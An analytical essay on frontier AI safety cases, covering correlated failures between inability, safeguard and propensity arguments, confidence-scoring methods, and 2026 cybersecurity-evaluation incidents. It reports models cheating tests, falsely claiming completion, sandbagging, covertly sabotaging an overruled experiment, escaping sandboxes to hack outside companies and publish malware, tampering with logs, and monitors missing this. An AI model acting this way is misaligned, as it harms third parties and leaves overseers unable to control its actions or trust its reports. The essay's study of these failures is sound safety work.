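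Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of correlation. AI agents share weights, training data and training pressures, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Human reviewers share biases. Research papers share methods and assumptions, some of which nobody has noticed. Three or more papers can be related even when no two of them are, so checking them in pairs isn't enough. The correlations can also change suddenly. For example, a new model that learns to manipulate its own training would invalidate, all at once, every paper that had ruled this out.

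They consider one simple remedy, in which an agent picks out a few key papers so that people have fewer correlations to think about. But people would then have to trust the agent's choice. In other sciences, later experiments gradually correct mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", and eventually abandoned the idea. But safety researchers might discover their mistake only after a company had released a dangerous model.

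Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents' errors are correlated, but they don't measure how strongly. They cite evidence that the errors are common. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. Such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, so errors may cluster in the research that is most difficult to check. But people can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, so the argument is stronger for future agents than for present ones. It would apply especially strongly to a safety case in which the same model helped to write the capability tests, monitored the system and carried out the alignment audit.

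### How far the published cases go

The table applies the objection to eight sketches and reports. "Partly" means that a document addresses the question for only some of its arguments or leaves the rule unclear.

| Sketch or report | Does it say how its legs combine? | Does it name shared assumptions? | Does it estimate dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Yes: an order, and a conditional rule for alternatives | Partly: between copies of a model and between repeated attempts | No |
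| Goemans and colleagues | Partly: tests for known attacks, monitoring for unknown ones | Partly: sandbagging and missing risk models, as doubts about the tests | No |
| Balesni and colleagues | Yes: a product of conditional probabilities | Yes: full elicitation and no sandbagging | No, but its control argument assumes a misaligned model |
| Dassanayake and colleagues | Partly: audits can support the other two legs | Yes: inability and safeguards both need capability to stay below some level | No |
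| OpenAI, September and November 2026 | Partly: layers back each other up, with no rule for the total | Partly: evaluation awareness, and monitors' reliance on written reasoning | None published |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Yes: a sum of products | Yes: weak covert capabilities | No: a verbal grade for each claim |
| York case study | Partly: controls arranged by hazard and stage | No | No |
| RobotCorp | Yes: four properties that should be jointly sufficient | Yes: two open defeaters about shared weaknesses | No |

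The critics are right that nobody estimates the dependence between legs, but some do examine it. Four of the eight identify something that several legs share, and three others do so in part. The RobotCorp team did this most directly. Its list of 18 defeaters includes the concerns that the four properties might share a failure mode and that both inability claims rest on the same testing method. The team rated both as serious and left them unresolved.

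Balesni and colleagues assumed in their control argument that the model is misaligned, which made one dependence harmless, though they did not measure it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes an order in which developers should tackle defeaters, but leaves the wider problem of defeaters that depend on each other to future work.

### The reply that a sketch only shows structure

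Researchers who write sketches can reply that they only mean to show how an argument might fit together. AISI described its planned sketches as safety cases for models more advanced than those that exist today. Nobody can test those models, so any estimate of how their safeguards and propensities are related would be a guess. The York researchers likewise present their case study as a foundation for later work.

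This is a good answer to a demand for numbers. But dependence is also part of an argument's structure, which a sketch can show without numbers. Before running any tests, Larch could draw one box labelled "the testers drew out the model's full ability", with arrows to both the inability leg and the safeguard leg. The RobotCorp team recorded its two doubts about shared weaknesses without having gathered any evidence for its new safeguards.

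Sketches also influence later safety cases. AISI researchers built some of their templates directly on the work of Clymer and colleagues, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. If a widely used template leaves out the shared assumptions, developers who fill it in will probably leave them out too.

Anthropic and OpenAI can't use this reply for their own reports, which concern models their staff already use. They can fairly say that the field has no accepted way to measure dependence. But Anthropic could still say which of its grades would change, and by how much, if its models had strong covert capabilities, since it already makes judgements of that kind for almost every other claim in the report.

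## The view that confidence belongs to the whole argument

The RobotCorp team recorded its doubts about shared weaknesses as defeaters and left them open. Some safety engineers would treat an open defeater much more severely. They see a safety case as one argument, which a reviewer should judge by looking for doubts anywhere in it and closing them. They think the conclusion has no support while a serious doubt stays open, however well the other legs score.

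Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI, proposed a method along these lines in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing traditional safety cases work poorly for autonomous systems that rely on machine learning. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argue that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. They calculate probabilities only for arguments that have already passed a logical review.

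### Logic first, probability last

An Assurance 2.0 case is a tree of claims. Each step supports a parent claim with one or more subclaims and usually a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the step is valid. Together, the subclaims and the side-claim should logically entail the parent. For example, Larch might claim that criminals will not cause a major attack with its model, and support this by examining three kinds of attack. The side-claim would be that no other kinds matter. Writing it down gives reviewers a specific claim to dispute. The doubts that Goemans and colleagues had about their list of risk models are doubts about this kind of side-claim.

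Evidence enters the tree in two stages. Larch first makes a claim about what it measured, for example that the model failed 50 practice break-ins. It then makes a claim about what the result means, that the model cannot break into a well-defended network. Reviewers test the second claim by comparing how likely the result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. A capable model that was sandbagging would also have failed the break-ins, so if sandbagging is plausible, the 50 failures are only weak evidence for the second claim.

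Once the tree is complete, reviewers look for defeaters. They must refute each one, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. Reviewers assess probability last. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), a two-page summary, Bloomfield and Rushby call the available methods for doing so "fairly weak" and value them mainly for matching a developer's effort to the risk.

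This order changes the purpose of a second leg. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) think of each leg as removing some of the concerns about the claim, and they accept the claim only when both legs are sound. They reject the view, held by some engineers, that the legs are alternatives and a reviewer who dislikes one can rely on the other.

Larch's case near the handover would fail that test, because its inability claim had only a 60% chance of holding all year. An Assurance 2.0 reviewer would object that the claim has an open defeater, since better prompts could push the model past the threshold. Larch could drop the claim and rely on safeguards alone, but it would get no credit for evidence that the risk is lower.

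A better option is to restate the claim as something the evidence can support, such as "there is at most a 40% chance that the model crosses the threshold this year". Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this when the goal is itself a probability. The numbers are then part of the argument, and Larch has to justify the rule that combines them, including any assumption that the legs fail independently. Balesni and colleagues' product and Anthropic's sum of products already make their factors part of the argument, though Anthropic expresses its factors in words.

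### A trial on the cyber template

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a small part of Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, the claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim has three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five more days, and the model goes offline within one more day. Including side-claims, such as the claim that no delays occur between the steps, seven parts of the argument need a probability.

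Barrett and colleagues gave each part of the fragment an illustrative confidence between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gives about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. They also added up the doubts (100% minus the confidence in each part), which came to 150% and left no confidence in the claim. To be 95% confident in the fragment, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every part, and the fragment is only a small portion of the whole case.

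They give several reasons why such numbers are hard to get and easy to misread:

- Somebody has to judge whether executives would really withdraw a profitable model under pressure, and no data can settle that.
- Every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the total, so a developer that spells out its assumptions scores worse than one that leaves them unstated.
- Multiplying assumes that the claims are independent, although the same team and budget may be responsible for monitoring, revision and shutdown.

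Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the numbers by hand to correct for the second problem, but Barrett and colleagues find such adjustments ad hoc. On the third problem, Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined the fragment and concluded that multiplication gives an exact answer here, because each subclaim already supposes that the previous step succeeded. The low result comes from the inputs, which Barrett and colleagues had made up.

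Multiplication is usually less suitable. Bloomfield and Rushby recommended multiplying confidences or adding doubts in earlier work, but no longer do so for general use because both calculations largely ignore the argument's structure. For three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, they calculate the confidence in the parent claim in seven ways and get results from 55% to 99.7%. The appropriate calculation depends on whether the subclaims are successive steps, cover separate hazards, or give different evidence for the same conclusion.

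The fragment also raises a problem that no formula can solve. The template relies on monitoring to catch unforeseen attacks, and the monitoring might miss one. Assurance 2.0 lets a developer accept a residual doubt like this only after assessing its risk, but the developer can't assess the risk from an attack it hasn't imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing that the world could absorb such an attack, but they do not develop the argument.

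Working engineers are sceptical of quantitative methods too. Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of them had a negative view of these methods and only one had a positive view. At most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence, so the logical half of the method isn't common practice either.

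### Fifty copies of one model as a panel

Barrett and colleagues used the Delphi method for the judgements that no data can settle. In this method, experts make separate forecasts, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. They didn't have access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The panel went through up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had varied least between rounds.

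As a check, they ran the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often things happened. They then asked it about the eight defeaters in the cyber template. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being right. It gave the eighth, that a model schemes and gets past the further training meant to expose it, a 19% chance. Over ten repeat runs, the estimates had standard deviations of only four to seven percentage points.

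A repeatable process is better than a meeting whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct, but repeatability doesn't make the estimates accurate. The 50 copies share the same model weights, so their agreement is much closer to one opinion than to 50, for the reasons Bowkis and colleagues give about AI researchers. The weighting favors copies that keep their original estimates, although revising estimates is much of the point of the Delphi method. The panel's estimates for seven quite different doubts fell within 11 points of each other, which suggests that it could not tell them apart very well. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

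### Which doubts to close first, and what to tell executives

Barrett and colleagues want people with opposite incentives to find the doubts. The developer's team argues for safety, and challengers inside and outside the company argue against it, much as defence and prosecution do in court. They cite a missile defence system whose outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

A developer can't investigate every doubt at once. Barrett and colleagues would start with defeaters that attack the logic of the argument, then take those that would force the largest redesign if they proved right. They rank the rest with a score:

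score = (probability that the doubt is right + gain in overall confidence from refuting it) / effort

Each term ranges from 0 to 1, and a developer can weight the terms differently. In their example, the concern that monitoring would miss new attacks for weeks scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. The concern that managers would ignore the shutdown procedure scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85, so the developer investigates monitoring first.

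With equal weights, the formula favours likely doubts over damaging ones. Suppose a developer uses the panel's 19% estimate for scheming, and refuting this doubt would raise overall confidence by 0.5, a very large gain. If refuting it took the same effort as refuting the monitoring doubt, the scheming doubt would score 1.15 and still rank second. Barrett and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights.

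An executive who has to approve a release will not read the whole tree. Barrett and colleagues recommend a one-page chart with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. The numerical confidence in their mock-up is low, which they think should prompt questions. They also advise developers to define "unacceptable risk" in numbers, and to state a 10% chance of harm rather than a 90% chance of no harm, because people take more risks when they hear the second version. The evaluator can add a signed statement of which doubts they explored and what evidence would change their mind.

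Some engineers prefer a simple count, such as "16 of 18 doubts resolved". This is easy to understand, but Diemert, Shortt and Weber note that it doesn't define how much confidence grows when a developer resolves a doubt. For example, the two unresolved doubts could be the most important.

### Scoring the same two legs

The method matters a great deal even for two legs. Suppose Larch is 90% confident in its inability leg and 80% confident in its safeguard leg, and either leg alone would show that criminals will not cause a major attack with its model.

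Multiplying the confidences gives 72%. Subtracting the summed doubts from 100% gives at least 70%, whether or not the legs are independent. Both figures are for the chance that both legs are right, but Larch needs only one to be right. Treating either figure as confidence in the claim would mean that finding a second reason to believe it made Larch less sure. If the legs' errors are independent, multiplying the doubts gives a 2% chance that both legs are wrong, and so 98% confidence in the claim.

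Bloomfield and Rushby would multiply the 98% by the confidence in the side-claim that the legs are different enough. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 88%, which is lower than the inability leg alone. In their own example, testing at 95% and an automated analysis of the code at 90% give 99.5% together. The adjustment reduces this to 89.5%, which is lower than testing alone. They conclude that diversity adds little when its side-claim is weak, but the figure is this low because the rule gives no credit for the case where the side-claim is false. Larch would still have its stronger leg in that case, and counting it gives 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 90%, or about 97%.

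Subjective logic, a form of probability calculus, separates disbelief in a claim from uncertainty about it. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which sum to 1, and uncertainty is the share the evidence hasn't yet settled. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) assigns an opinion to each part of an argument and a rule to each connection, so that the opinion about the top claim follows step by step from the evidence. If r results favour a claim and s count against it, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2).

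Larch might have reached 80% confidence in its safeguards in two ways. If they withstood all three red-team exercises, belief is 0.6, disbelief is 0 and uncertainty is 0.4. If they withstood 15 of 18 exercises, belief is 0.75, disbelief is 0.15 and uncertainty is 0.1. Splitting the uncertainty evenly between belief and disbelief gives 80% in both cases. But Larch should run more tests in the first case and repair the safeguards in the second, and a manager who sees only the 80% can't tell which is needed.

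The table uses the first case for the safeguards, and eight favourable results with none against for the inability leg.

| Method | Combined result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the confidences | 72% | Both legs must be right, with independent errors |
| Add up the doubts | At least 70% | Both legs must be right |
| Multiply the doubts | 98% | Either leg is enough, with independent errors |
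| Subjective logic, either leg enough | Belief 0.92, uncertainty 0.08 (98%) | The same |
| Subjective logic, pooled evidence | Belief 0.85, uncertainty 0.15 (92%) | The legs are separate evidence for one claim |
| Subjective logic, averaged evidence | Belief 0.73, uncertainty 0.27 (87%) | The legs' evidence overlaps |
| Verbal grades | No fixed result | Readers understand the words in the same way |

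So subjective logic still requires the developer to decide how the legs are related, but it has the advantage of making the developer choose openly, by picking a rule. It also counts doubt about the inferences themselves. In Herd and colleagues' worked example, a developer that is completely sure of its evidence still ends with a belief of only 0.86 in the top claim, because each step adds a little uncertainty. They concede that developers often break the independence assumption behind the main rules, for instance when several measurements come from the same dataset or the same AI model, and in a frontier safety case the legs nearly always concern the same model.

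Verbal grades avoid false precision, and whoever assigns the overall grade can allow for dependence without a formula. But other people can't check how they did it. If Larch calls the failure of each leg "unlikely", one board member might take that to mean 5% and another 30%. If the legs are independent, the first would put the chance that both fail at 0.25% and the second at 9%. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood "fair chance" differently. They also cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers trusted numerical risk estimates over their engineers' serious worries about rubber seals in cold weather.

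Grades are more useful with a rule for how they add up. Bloomfield and Rushby grade leftover risks as significant, minor, manageable or negligible. One minor risk is tolerable, and ten might be, but a hundred would not be, so the developer has to count them. Anthropic's grades, including the four that support its judgment of "very unlikely", have no such rule.

### How many bits one argument supplies

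Evidence can be measured in bits, which add. The number of bits a result provides is the base-2 logarithm of its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. One bit halves the odds that the claim is false, and three bits divide them by eight.

Experts can differ widely about the size of these numbers. In a 2024 online exchange about Clymer and colleagues' report, a critic guessed that the currently practical versions of some of its propensity arguments supply 0.3 to 1 bit. One of the report's authors replied that testbeds alone could supply 2 to 3 bits, but neither showed a calculation. A testbed is a set of models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, to see whether a detection method can pick them out.

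The gap between the two ranges is large. If Larch starts with a 20% chance that its model is scheming, the critic's range would lower it to between 17% and 11%, and the author's to between 6% and 3%. The critic also wanted to reserve the word "acceptable" for a chance of doom of 0.1% or less. Getting from 20% to 0.1% takes about eight bits, which would require three independent arguments of 3 bits each, or 27 of 0.3 bits each.

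The bits from two results add only if the first result doesn't change how surprising the second would be. Suppose a scheming model has a 25% chance of passing each of two audits, while an honest model always passes. Passing either audit alone supplies two bits. But if most of that 25% comes from a 20% chance that the scheming model recognises audits in general and passes them all, its chance of passing both is about 20%, instead of the 6% that independence would give. The two passes together then supply 2.3 bits instead of four, so the second audit adds only 0.3. Two experts could agree about each audit and still disagree about how much evidence the pair supplies.

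### The reply that a decision needs a risk level

A board that has to decide on a release can fairly object that a sound argument doesn't tell it how much risk it is accepting. Bloomfield himself supplies a way to work this out. In slides for a conference panel on nuclear software, Bloomfield (2024) estimates a system's expected failure rate from three numbers:

expected rate = target rate × confidence + worst-case rate × (1 − confidence)

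Larch's target is at most a 0.1% chance per year of a major attack. If Larch is 95% confident that its argument meets the target, and the chance could be as high as 10% if the argument is wrong, the expected rate could be as high as about 0.6%. That is six times the target, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. At 99% confidence the figure falls to 0.2%, so a reviewer who reports only that the argument is sound leaves out the most important number, the level of confidence in it.

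Older industries can manage without that number because following their standards implies a level of risk. The standard for aircraft software defines five levels according to the risk the software poses and sets out how much evidence each requires, with 71 objectives for the most critical. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no equivalent, so each developer has to decide for itself how much assurance is enough.

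The other difficulty is that hardly any current frontier safety case could be indefeasible. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that Claim 1, about covert capabilities, could be wrong. That doubt is credible, and confirming it would change the verdict, so the conclusion has no support by the Assurance 2.0 standard. This may well be the right judgement of the argument, but Anthropic's staff were already using the models, and the company still had to choose between adding monitoring, reducing access and stopping use entirely. Bloomfield and Rushby endorse rough numbers for that kind of choice. They distrust the absolute confidence their formulas produce, but think the formulas can show which of two versions of a case is stronger and where more evidence would help most. Barrett and colleagues agree.

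## Does growing capability defeat all three legs at once?

Replacing a model with a stronger one puts all three legs of a safety case at risk, because they depend, respectively, on limits to the model's dangerous skills, its skill at attacking safeguards, and its ability to hide its dispositions. If progress removed all these limits together, capability would be a common cause of failure.

### Four ways to lose a leg

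The limits need not disappear together, because different abilities remove them.

| What the stronger model does | Leg it defeats | What it needs | Does it need a reason to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the danger threshold | Inability | Skill at the harmful task | No |
| Sandbags on the capability tests | Inability | Ability to recognise tests and fail them convincingly | Yes |
| Finds attacks that the red team missed | Safeguard | Skill at attacking, and persistence | No |
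| Behaves better in audits than in real use | Propensity | Ability to recognise tests | Usually |

Growing capability defeats all three legs at once only if the model also becomes deceptive. Suppose Larch's next model is much better at hacking. Its skill passes the danger threshold, so Larch loses the inability leg. The same skill may let the model evade monitoring in a way Larch's red team missed, which would defeat the safeguard leg too. Larch's audits would still provide some evidence about the model's dispositions, unless the model could recognise the audits and had a reason to behave differently during them.

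If a model openly crosses the threshold, it does well on the capability tests, so Larch knows it must stop relying on inability. The other three failures would be harder to notice because they leave the evidence looking as good as before.

Anthropic's August risk report covers several reasons a model might sandbag, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The model might want to be deployed or to face less monitoring, people might have told it to underperform, or it might be reluctant to behave dishonestly. A model with that reluctance would presumably do badly on a test of how well it can deceive, so a good disposition could make its covert capabilities look weaker than they are.

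### Reasons the legs might fail separately

In misuse, the adversary is a person. A better model gives Larch's criminal customers more help, which weakens the inability leg, but Larch's filters still have to block the same criminals. A model that is not misaligned also has no reason of its own to hide its skills from testers. The full chain of failures is therefore mainly a concern when a model acts against its developer.

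A model's ability to hide what it is doing may lag behind its other skills. Breaking into a network is a different task from doing so while a monitor reads the model's reasoning, and a developer can test the two separately. If models become dangerous hackers well before they can hide what they are doing, monitoring can still support the safety case after the inability leg has failed.

Developers can also use stronger models as overseers. A monitor as capable as the agent it watches should understand attacks that a weaker one would miss. But the two may share blind spots, so this argument needs evidence about how models judge one another's work.

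### How often models mention that they may be in a test

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. An automated auditor placed each of 12 models in a simulated AI company, as a research agent whose managers had overruled its objections to an experiment. It ran the scenario 20 times per model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible evaluation in 12 of 20 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in five. No other company's model did so in more than two.

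Gemini 3.1 Pro did not behave better in runs where it mentioned a possible evaluation. It secretly altered the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but these groups are too small to show that awareness made any difference. Of the other eleven models, ten never covertly sabotaged the experiment and one did so once.

These figures do not show test recognition rising steadily with capability, but they can't rule it out. A model that never mentions a test in 20 runs could still mention one in up to about 16% of runs. It could also recognise a test without writing that down. Lynch and colleagues cite studies by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic to support the concern that models may behave differently once they recognise an evaluation. They chose their main examples from runs in which the model mentioned no test, and say this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

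According to Kumari, Anthropic is responding to this problem by making its tests more realistic, for example by building scenarios from real internal transcripts. It also intends to keep arguments that do not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring after release. Anthropic concedes that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect, so a fall in the measured rate could mean that models recognise fewer tests or that they say so less often.

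### Two sets of incidents as natural tests

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Several protections were missing at the time, so the incidents are useful evidence of what the remaining ones could do.

| Protection | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four cases |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Nobody relied on it, since the test measured capability | The same |
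| Sandbox | In place, but the agents got out | Supposedly closed, but open by mistake |
| Filters used in released products | Off for the test | Off for the test |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | In use elsewhere, but not on this test | Mostly later reviews of a sample |
| The model's disposition | Failed | Failed, to different degrees |

Both companies had switched off the filters because a test of the most a model can do has to run without them. Otherwise, a low score might only show that the filters worked. Developers therefore weaken the safeguard leg to get evidence for the inability leg, and they do it with their newest models, whose abilities they know least about. This dependence comes from how people design tests, and a developer can reduce it by keeping on monitors that only watch, since these do not lower the model's score.

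Cyber tests also put unusual pressure on a model's disposition. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that these tests favour persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit flaws in software. They reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

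The sandbox depended on an unstated claim that the agents were unable to find unknown flaws in it. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents still found such flaws. The barrier between the agents and the barrier to the internet both relied on one internal service, so weaknesses in that service defeated both. In this case capability defeated a safeguard, and a stronger model would probably defeat safeguards more often.

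Capability is a weaker explanation of why the agents were inclined to get out, which OpenAI attributes mainly to training. When it reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that the model increasingly probed systems it should have left alone, and that training rewarded this. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also increased.

The test made things worse, because some of its tasks may have been impossible. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Capability still played some part, since OpenAI says that cheating has grown more complex as models have improved, and agents that spent more effort on reasoning were more likely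 to join the message board.

The monitoring failures had little to do with the agents' skill. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a security alert on 27 June that staff traced to an ExploitGym evaluation using the message board. The on-call team advised that the run need not be stopped. After a second alert, on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and repaired it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had seen message board activity and forbidden internet access as early as late May.

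Some of the absent protections would probably have helped. OpenAI found after the event that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the same models ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. It also found that its automatic reviewer, which checks an agent's actions, would have flagged many of the dangerous ones.

The agents were much better at hacking than at hiding what they had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's premises for METR. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used a message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, including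 by tampering with logs.

But the agents wrote openly about these deceptions in their reasoning, and according to OpenAI's technical report, none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that graders and monitors see. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents had tried to fool human reviewers. This supports the view that covert capabilities lag behind hacking skill, but it is not conclusive. The agents had a reason to fool the grader but may have had none to hide from people, and a test of covert capability has to give the model a reason to use it.

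The agents also knew somebody was grading them, and this made them behave worse. Some had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that a correct answer might not count without proof that they had found it properly. Many already had the answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

### Anthropic's four incidents

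Anthropic first described its cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). These three and a later fourth all happened in tests built by one outside partner, Irregular. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

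Capability did not defeat the sandbox, because no model had to escape. Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. After that layer failed, almost nothing except their training could keep the models out of other people's computers. The cases therefore test almost only the propensity leg, and four models failed that test in different ways.

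| Model | What it wrote about the target | What it did | What changed its behaviour in re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Tried to give up eight times, then broke into an outside system | Anthropic has not re-run this case |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company, but a permitted target | Attacked it in four separate runs | A notice forbidding access cut contact from 69% to 23%, and an explicit ban ended it |
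| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed | Only an unmistakable statement that the systems were real |
| Internal research model | Part of a simulation, until late in the run | Broke into an outside system, then stopped | Writing into its reasoning that the target was real |

The re-runs make the internal model's decision to stop look less reassuring. When Anthropic restarted it from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The early Opus 4.6 is easier to excuse. It tried to give up, but another fault in Anthropic's setup prevented it, so a good disposition led to a bad test result. When the internal model had a working way to quit, it did so every time within four turns of losing its intended target.

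In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. Anyone who uses a model's written reasoning as evidence for the propensity leg could make the same mistake.

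Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence the model had seen during the incident, one at a time, and they judged 79% of the items likely to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly said that the systems were likely real in only about 1% of its actions. In re-runs of one decision point, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before.

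Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 had information it didn't write down. The model admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, and in 27% when told the answer was private. Tools for reading the model's internal activity found signs that the target was real in 19% of the actions in which the model called it simulated, but Anthropic treats those tools as inconclusive. A model that admits more when told its answers are private could be hiding some of its doubts from its overseers, even if it isn't pursuing a hidden plan.

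In August, AISI reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own testing. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and run it without cyber filters, so the model's disposition was again the main protection.

### Would monitors have caught the models?

Anthropic ran several of its monitors on transcripts of the three original incidents, and they missed different things.

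| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber filters on released models | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Filter for Claude's autonomous coding mode | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Flagged the incident, mainly because the model had written that it had caused harm |

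The cyber filters support the argument that misuse safeguards can keep working as capability grows. They triggered almost immediately, because the instructions described an attack. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the filters still flagged more than 40% of turns, and one flag is enough to end a session. The models' skill did not hide their hacking from the filters. A criminal would try harder to disguise it, though, perhaps with help from another company's unfiltered model. Some partners use Mythos 5 without these filters, so for them the safeguard leg depends on whom Anthropic trusts with access.

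With Mythos 5, a propensity failure disabled a safeguard. The transcript monitor, a prompted copy of the older Claude Opus 4.8, accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was trying to mislead the monitor. The same bad reasoning led the model to act and the monitor to accept its actions, so the model's disposition and the monitor failed together without any covert capability.

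The other monitors did not share this weakness. The coding filter would have interrupted Mythos 5 repeatedly, though it did badly on the internal model, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. The transcript monitor caught the internal model. Between them, the two would have caught all three incidents, which is encouraging, but three incidents are very few.

The evidence on models as overseers is mixed. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence far better than the copy involved in the incident, so a capable overseer can notice evidence that an agent of the same kind has explained away. But when Anthropic replayed the internal model's investigation of whether the internet was real, the model reached the wrong answer again 75% of the time. A copy that sees the same material in the same order will often repeat the mistake, so the overseer needs different information, such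 as the agent's actions without its justifications.

### Is capability the cause, or training?

If capability alone drove these failures, each more capable model should behave worse than the last. Anthropic tested this by building simulated versions of the incidents. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted scope. In another, the model could not finish ordinary technical work without probing or breaking its sandbox. For six of the eight models tested, the table shows the share of runs in which the model took a severely harmful action in the first scenario and the share in which it tried to escape in the second.

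| Model, oldest first | Severely harmful action | Escape attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 is the outlier, and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic calls the most capable model in its comparisons, does much better. Anthropic partly attributes Mythos 5's result to a training choice. The company trained one version with some tasks designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, and another without them. It chose the second because employees found it more usable and alignment tests showed only a small difference. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks showed much less biased reasoning than the released Mythos 5.

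These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which it was. Anthropic doesn't know how well the results carry over to real systems. It also notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may teach models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

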